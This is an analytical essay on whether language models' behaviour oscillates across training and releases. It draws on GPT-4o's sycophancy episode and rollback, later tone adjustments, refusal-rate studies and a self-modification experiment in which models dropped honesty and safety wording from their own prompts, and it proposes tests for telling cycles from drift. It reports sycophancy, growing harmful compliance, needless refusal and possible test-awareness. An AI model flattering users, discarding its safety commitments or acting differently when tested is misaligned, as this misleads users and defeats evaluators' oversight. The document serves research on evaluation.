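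Models showed something closer to a cycle when they rewrote their own instructions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt, the text that instructs a model before a conversation begins. Each model could rewrite the prompt, test it and then continue or stop, usually for up to 20 rounds. Two Claude models chose to stop in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o did so in one of nine. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that it had included in an earlier version of the prompt.

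In one run, Stroganov told Gemini-3 Pro to make itself happier, and it kept returning to the same characters. It called itself the Weaver, the Gardener and the Resonator in rounds 10 to 12 and again in rounds 14 to 16, then the Weaver and the Gardener in rounds 19 and 20. Each new prompt came with a criticism of the previous one, for example that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow. As in the rock-paper-scissors loop, each version only had to seem better than the one before it.

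Only the prompt changed, not the model's weights. The new characters may not have changed its behaviour much. Stroganov checked 20 of GPT-4o's rewrites by comparing answers under the old and new prompts, and a blind judge found no reliable difference in any of them. Gemini wasn't checked because it was no longer available.

The missing experiment would repeat preference training for perhaps 20 rounds, each with new comparisons of the latest model's answers to contested questions. Researchers would keep every version and ask all of them the same questions, in several wordings and both orders, with reasoning on and off. They could then tabulate how closely each version's answers match every other version's, as in a cross-play matrix. If values settled, the late versions would differ from each other no more than two samples from the same version do. If values drifted, the match with the first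 version would keep falling. If they cycled, the match would fall and then rise again, for example from 90 per cent to 60 and back to 90.

Simulated annotators would help to identify why old stances return. In one arm of the experiment, three equal groups would rank three stances differently, so that the majority preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A (a Condorcet cycle). In the other arm, all the annotators would share one ranking. If old stances returned only in the first arm, the circular preferences would be the likely cause. If they returned in both, the training method would be a more likely explanation. Each arm would need several random seeds, and researchers would have to examine every run separately, because runs that cycle out of step can average out to a flat line.

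## How would oscillating values show in deployed models?

A released chatbot usually runs on one saved version of a model, whose weights stay the same while people use it. If its training had been cycling, users would notice nothing until the developer replaced that version with one from another point in the cycle. If training had instead converged to a mixed strategy, successive versions would behave alike, but each version would vary its answers when asked the same question repeatedly. At the equilibrium of the three-response game, for example, a model asked 100 times would give answers a and c about 36 times each and b about 27 times. These predictions come from theory, and researchers haven't observed either pattern in a released model. Varied answers wouldn't prove that a model had reached such an equilibrium, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random.

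Releases can also hide a cycle, because developers publish only some of the versions produced in training. If the developers of the rock-paper-scissors program released every third version, every release would play rock and the program would seem to have settled. If they released every second version, the releases would play rock, scissors, paper and rock again. Each release would lose to the one before it, even though every version in training beat its predecessor.

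A product's name doesn't show which version of a model it runs. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, all under the same name. Developers can also change a chatbot's behavior without any training by rewriting its system prompt.

### Signs of oscillation

The most direct sign would be a trait that reverses and then returns over three or more releases. GPT-4o's use of emoji comes close. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced more emoji in January 2025 and fewer in March. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the default model in May 2026, used "fewer gratuitous emoji". The announcements don't include counts, so they don't show whether emoji became more common again in between or OpenAI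 simply kept reducing them.

A second sign is that people prefer a new version to the last one but not to an older one. Such a loop needs at least three versions, so it isn't enough that some users evidently preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5, which replaced it in August 2025. Within a day of the change, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2025).

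Old faults might also reappear after developers fix new ones. For example, training a chatbot not to flatter users might make it evasive, and correcting the evasiveness might bring back the flattery. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found the first half of such a pattern. Models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with users much less than earlier systems such as ChatGPT-3.5 did, but took a neutral position much more often. The cycle would be complete only if agreement rose again after developers reduced the neutral answers.

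The strongest evidence would come from saved versions of a single training run. If a trait kept rising and falling while the reward and the developer's instructions stayed the same, neither could explain the change. The closest published measurements compare stages of training instead. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 open checkpoints from five model lineages. Models that had only been pretrained rarely dropped a correct answer when the user objected, but every checkpoint from later stages did, so this kind of sycophancy appeared after pretraining and stayed. However, the study averaged fewer than three checkpoints per lineage, too few to show a cycle within one stage.

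### GPT-4o and the return of an old version

The best-documented reversal began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI traced this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

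OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The standard tests looked good, none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results. By Sunday 27 April it had seen the problem and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

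The old behaviour came back because OpenAI reinstated the old model, not because further training led back to it. The rise in sycophancy doesn't look like part of a preference cycle either, because the rewards themselves had changed. Had OpenAI continued to train on the same ratings, the model would more likely have drifted further towards agreeable answers. In June 2025, OpenAI similarly withdrew a version of its reasoning model o4-mini less than a week after releasing it. The company had meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but automatic monitoring found more flagged content.

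### From too agreeable to too cold

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025, and users soon complained that it was too cold. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* and the model notes record how the company then adjusted the default tone:

| Date | Model | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer, after feedback that it was too reserved |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Warmer and more conversational |
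| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Keeps the warmer tone |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer unnecessary caveats |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in conversation, fewer overly long answers |

The notes don't establish an oscillation, although together with the events of April they look like one, from too agreeable to too reserved, then warmer, then more measured. They contain the company's descriptions rather than measurements, and a chatbot can be both conversational and measured. The change of 22 January was also an edit to the system prompt, so it can't be evidence of a cycle in training.

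Warmth and sycophancy may also be separate traits. OpenAI described warmth as small acknowledgements like "Good question", and sycophancy as excessive flattery that can feel insincere. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that OpenAI found no increase in flattery in internal tests after the August change. If those tests were accurate, sycophancy rose and fell once, while warmth changed separately.

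Independent tests also point to a fall in sycophancy between the two models. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a language model play a user with delusional, conspiratorial or pseudo-scientific ideas. Each conversation lasted 20 turns, and two research assistants rated ChatGPT's replies for behaviours such as flattering the user, reinforcing delusions and pushing back. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, but GPT-5 was only slightly better at helpful behaviours such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help. The comparison covers only 14 conversations per condition, and the two raters agreed only moderately.

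Over-correction, in which each fix overshoots, is the most plausible explanation for the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and back towards warmth. After the April update, OpenAI said it would steer its training and system prompts away from sycophancy. GPT-5 was less sycophantic, but users found it too reserved, and OpenAI made it warmer eight days after launch. OpenAI didn't attribute GPT-5's reserve to the work against sycophancy in its release notes, so the link remains an inference.

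Complaints alone could cause such swings. Suppose half of all users like a warm chatbot, the other half like a plain one, and people mostly give feedback when they are unhappy. Each version then draws complaints mainly from the users who prefer the other. A developer who follows the latest complaints will keep switching, although nobody's taste has changed and the preferences don't form a cycle.

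Letting users choose a model's tone removes some of that pressure. OpenAI acknowledged after the April update that a single default couldn't suit its 500 million weekly users. Since December 2025, users have been able to adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is and how often it uses emoji.

### Are refusals swinging too?

Developers also have to balance refusing too many harmless requests against helping with too many harmful ones. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) measured the second problem in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. They sent the same 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of models from four developers and had people rate how harmful the answers were. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused substantially less often than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to about 27 per cent of the prompts, 8 percentage points more than GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5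 did so for about 19 per cent, 10 points more than Claude Sonnet 3.5.

The size of the increase is uncertain because the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for the older models. Both show an overall rise for GPT and Claude. But for prompts without images, GPT-4o's rate is 4 per cent in the main text and 30 per cent in the appendix, so GPT-5's 26 per cent could be a steep rise or a small fall. The raters also changed, from a panel of 17 to one of 12. Stricter rating can't fully explain the increase, because it would have raised every model's rate, and Mistral's models did slightly better in the second round.

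This is a change in one direction rather than an oscillation. The study also can't show whether the older models refused too much, because every prompt tried to draw out a harmful answer. To test that, Ford and colleagues would have needed harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process. A drop in refusals could then count as an improvement if it occurred mainly on the harmless requests.

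Refusals can also change as a side effect of other training. After Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on correct medical advice, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 87 to 79 per cent. That drop is about as large as the rise in harmful answers from GPT-4o to GPT-5. But Kaplan's test used 35 requests and could reliably detect only changes of 11 points or more, so the drop may be noise.

An overall refusal rate can hide opposite changes on different subjects. OpenAI tightened its guidance on conversations with teenagers in December 2025, then removed "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats from GPT-5.3 Instant's answers in March 2026. A test with many questions from teenagers might show a model becoming stricter, while a test of everyday advice might show it becoming less strict.

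### When the written target moves

The December change was one of several edits to OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In September 2025 the company replaced its guidance on refusals with "safe completion", which aims for more helpful and transparent answers near safety limits. In October it extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added guidance against language that could make users emotionally reliant on the model. Larger revisions followed in 2026. In January Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why the model should act in certain ways. In October OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values and retired much of its detailed style guidance.

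Changes like these can produce a reversal even if every training run converges. Suppose developers write guidance that models should refuse questions about drug doses, revise it so that models answer them with care, and then restore the refusal. The refusal rate would fall and then rise, even though each model did what its developers wanted.

The dates of a document and a release don't show which one caused the other. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in September 2025, five weeks after releasing GPT-5, and wrote that it was updating the guidance "to better reflect how our systems are evolving". A developer may therefore change a model first and the document later. Guidance also can't explain behaviour it forbids. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, so the training rewards didn't match the written guidance.

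### Why two releases can never establish a cycle

If a model gives warm answers 30 per cent of the time and its successor 50 per cent, the next release could reach 70 per cent if the trait is drifting, stay at 50 if it has moved to a new level, or go back to 30 if it is halfway through a cycle. The first two measurements are consistent with all three. Testing more prompts would make the difference between the releases more certain, but it wouldn't show what comes next. The comparison by Ford and colleagues therefore can't establish a cycle.

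Three releases are enough to show a trait returning to an earlier value, but one return is weak evidence of a cycle. Even if the trait never changes, measurement noise will make the middle of three scores the highest or lowest two-thirds of the time. A real return could also be the last swing before the trait settles after an over-correction. A two-way swing needs at least five releases to return to its starting point twice, and a three-step cycle like rock, paper, scissors needs at least seven, though even repeated returns would not show the cause.

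Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three successive generations in each of four families of open models, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They used five trustworthiness benchmarks with three prompt templates each, for a total of 180 evaluations and 36,000 individual decisions. The average change between consecutive generations was well above what they would expect if there were no real change. But this average ignores the direction of each change, so scores of 60, 70 and 60 count as the same amount of change as scores of 60, 70 and 80. The result is therefore good evidence that models change between generations, but not that they cycle.

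Averages over many developers can hide cycles too. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted many models' sycophancy against their release dates. Every model gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, and there had been no significant upward trend since 2024. The lack of an upward trend would also occur if sycophancy rose and fell across each developer's successive models, but at different times for different developers.

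### A test that could tell the explanations apart

To find out whether a series of models is cycling, researchers would have to compare all the versions under the same conditions:

1. Keep every release, with its system prompt and settings, and some saved versions from between releases.
2. Put a fixed set of questions to all of them within a few days, in several wordings and with many samples per question. Pair harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar.
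3. Sample each version twice to measure the noise.
4. Count how often each version shows the traits of interest, such as flattering the user, dropping a correct answer or refusing.
5. Have one fixed panel compare the answers of every pair of versions without knowing which is which, and record the results in a cross-play matrix.
6. Score every version against every edition of the developer's guidance.

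The possible explanations would then produce different results:

| Explanation | Successive releases, for example | What the other checks would show |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 51, 49, 52, 50 and 51% warm answers | Two samples of one version differ just as much |
| Drift | 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% | The change continues in one direction |
| Over-correction that settles | 70, 40, 55, 48 and 51% | The swings shrink, and the panel's preferences form a consistent ranking |
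| Moved target | 30, 30, 60, 60 and 30% | Each version fits the guidance it was trained on best |
| Circular preferences | Warm, cautious, blunt, warm, cautious | The panel prefers each version to the last, but the first to the third |

The last row needs three styles because a single scale, such as warmth or answer length, rarely produces circular majorities.

The panel can detect circular preferences, but not every cycle in training. Even if the panel consistently prefers 50 per cent warm answers, over-correction or a safety penalty that keeps rising and falling can make the share alternate between 70 and 30 per cent. To trace such a swing to the training method, researchers would need saved versions of the model from a run with fixed rewards and guidance. For closed models, only the developers have these.

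Chance can also create apparent loops. Five versions can form ten groups of three, and if the panel chose by coin toss, an average of 2.5 of these groups would form loops. Ruling out chance takes many comparisons of each pair. Detecting small changes in a trait also takes many questions, because halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many. With 35 requests, the smallest change that Kaplan's harmful-request test could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points, depending on the model and settings. Detecting a 5-point change would take roughly 170 to 740 requests.

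Testing everything within a few days also guards against possible changes in the panel's tastes and in the model behind a name. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint (the address through which other programs use a model) two months apart, its behaviour had completely reversed. They couldn't tell from the outside what OpenAI had changed.

Test results also depend on whether researchers use the API or the ChatGPT app. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. Someone who tested GPT-4o through the API and GPT-5 in the app would find that harmful behaviour fell nearly sixfold, although it fell threefold when both were tested in the app.

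Changes to a model's settings can also create false reversals. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning and accidentally reduced its "Extended" setting too, which it restored on 4 February. Because reasoning can hide a harmful tendency, such a tendency could in principle appear in January and disappear in February without any change to the weights. A modest cut might make no difference, since a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change in Kaplan's small model, but researchers can only check this if they record the setting.

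### Costs for users and safety evaluators

People who rely on a chatbot would have to adapt each time its behaviour changed. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that users had formed strong attachments to ChatGPT's personality and protested openly when it changed. Such changes matter more when people ask for personal advice, which OpenAI said after the April update had become much more common. Someone who described the same crisis to ChatGPT before, during and after that update could have received steadier advice, then encouragement to act on impulse, then steadier advice again.

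If a model oscillated between releases, a safety test result could soon be out of date. Suppose a model complies with 5 per cent of harmful requests in one release and 25 per cent in the next, and keeps alternating. An evaluator who tested every second release would record the same rate each time and conclude that the model was stable. *The Moving Target* criticises developers and reviewers for reporting safety scores without saying when they were measured or whether they apply to later versions.

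Running old tests on every release would catch the return of a known fault. After the April update, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release checks. However, a test for one fault can miss the opposite fault. In August 2025, the company's sycophancy tests could show that GPT-5 didn't flatter people too much, but not that people would find it cold. Developers therefore need to test for both faults in each pair, such as flattery and coldness, or harmful compliance and needless refusal.

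Old tests can also miss a fault that returns in a new form, as KataGo's weakness to ring attacks did. Models may learn the answers if the questions end up in their training data, or behave differently when they recognise a test. Kaplan's questions looked like a test. Answers to the most test-like ones changed at least as much as answers to the others, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that recognising a test affected the results.

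When evaluators discover a fault, they can run the same test on older versions to find out whether the fault is new. For closed models, they can do this only if the developer keeps those versions available. GPT-5.1 was in ChatGPT for only four months, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the app in February 2026, although it made no change to the API at that time. Open models don't have this problem because anyone can keep a copy of the weights.
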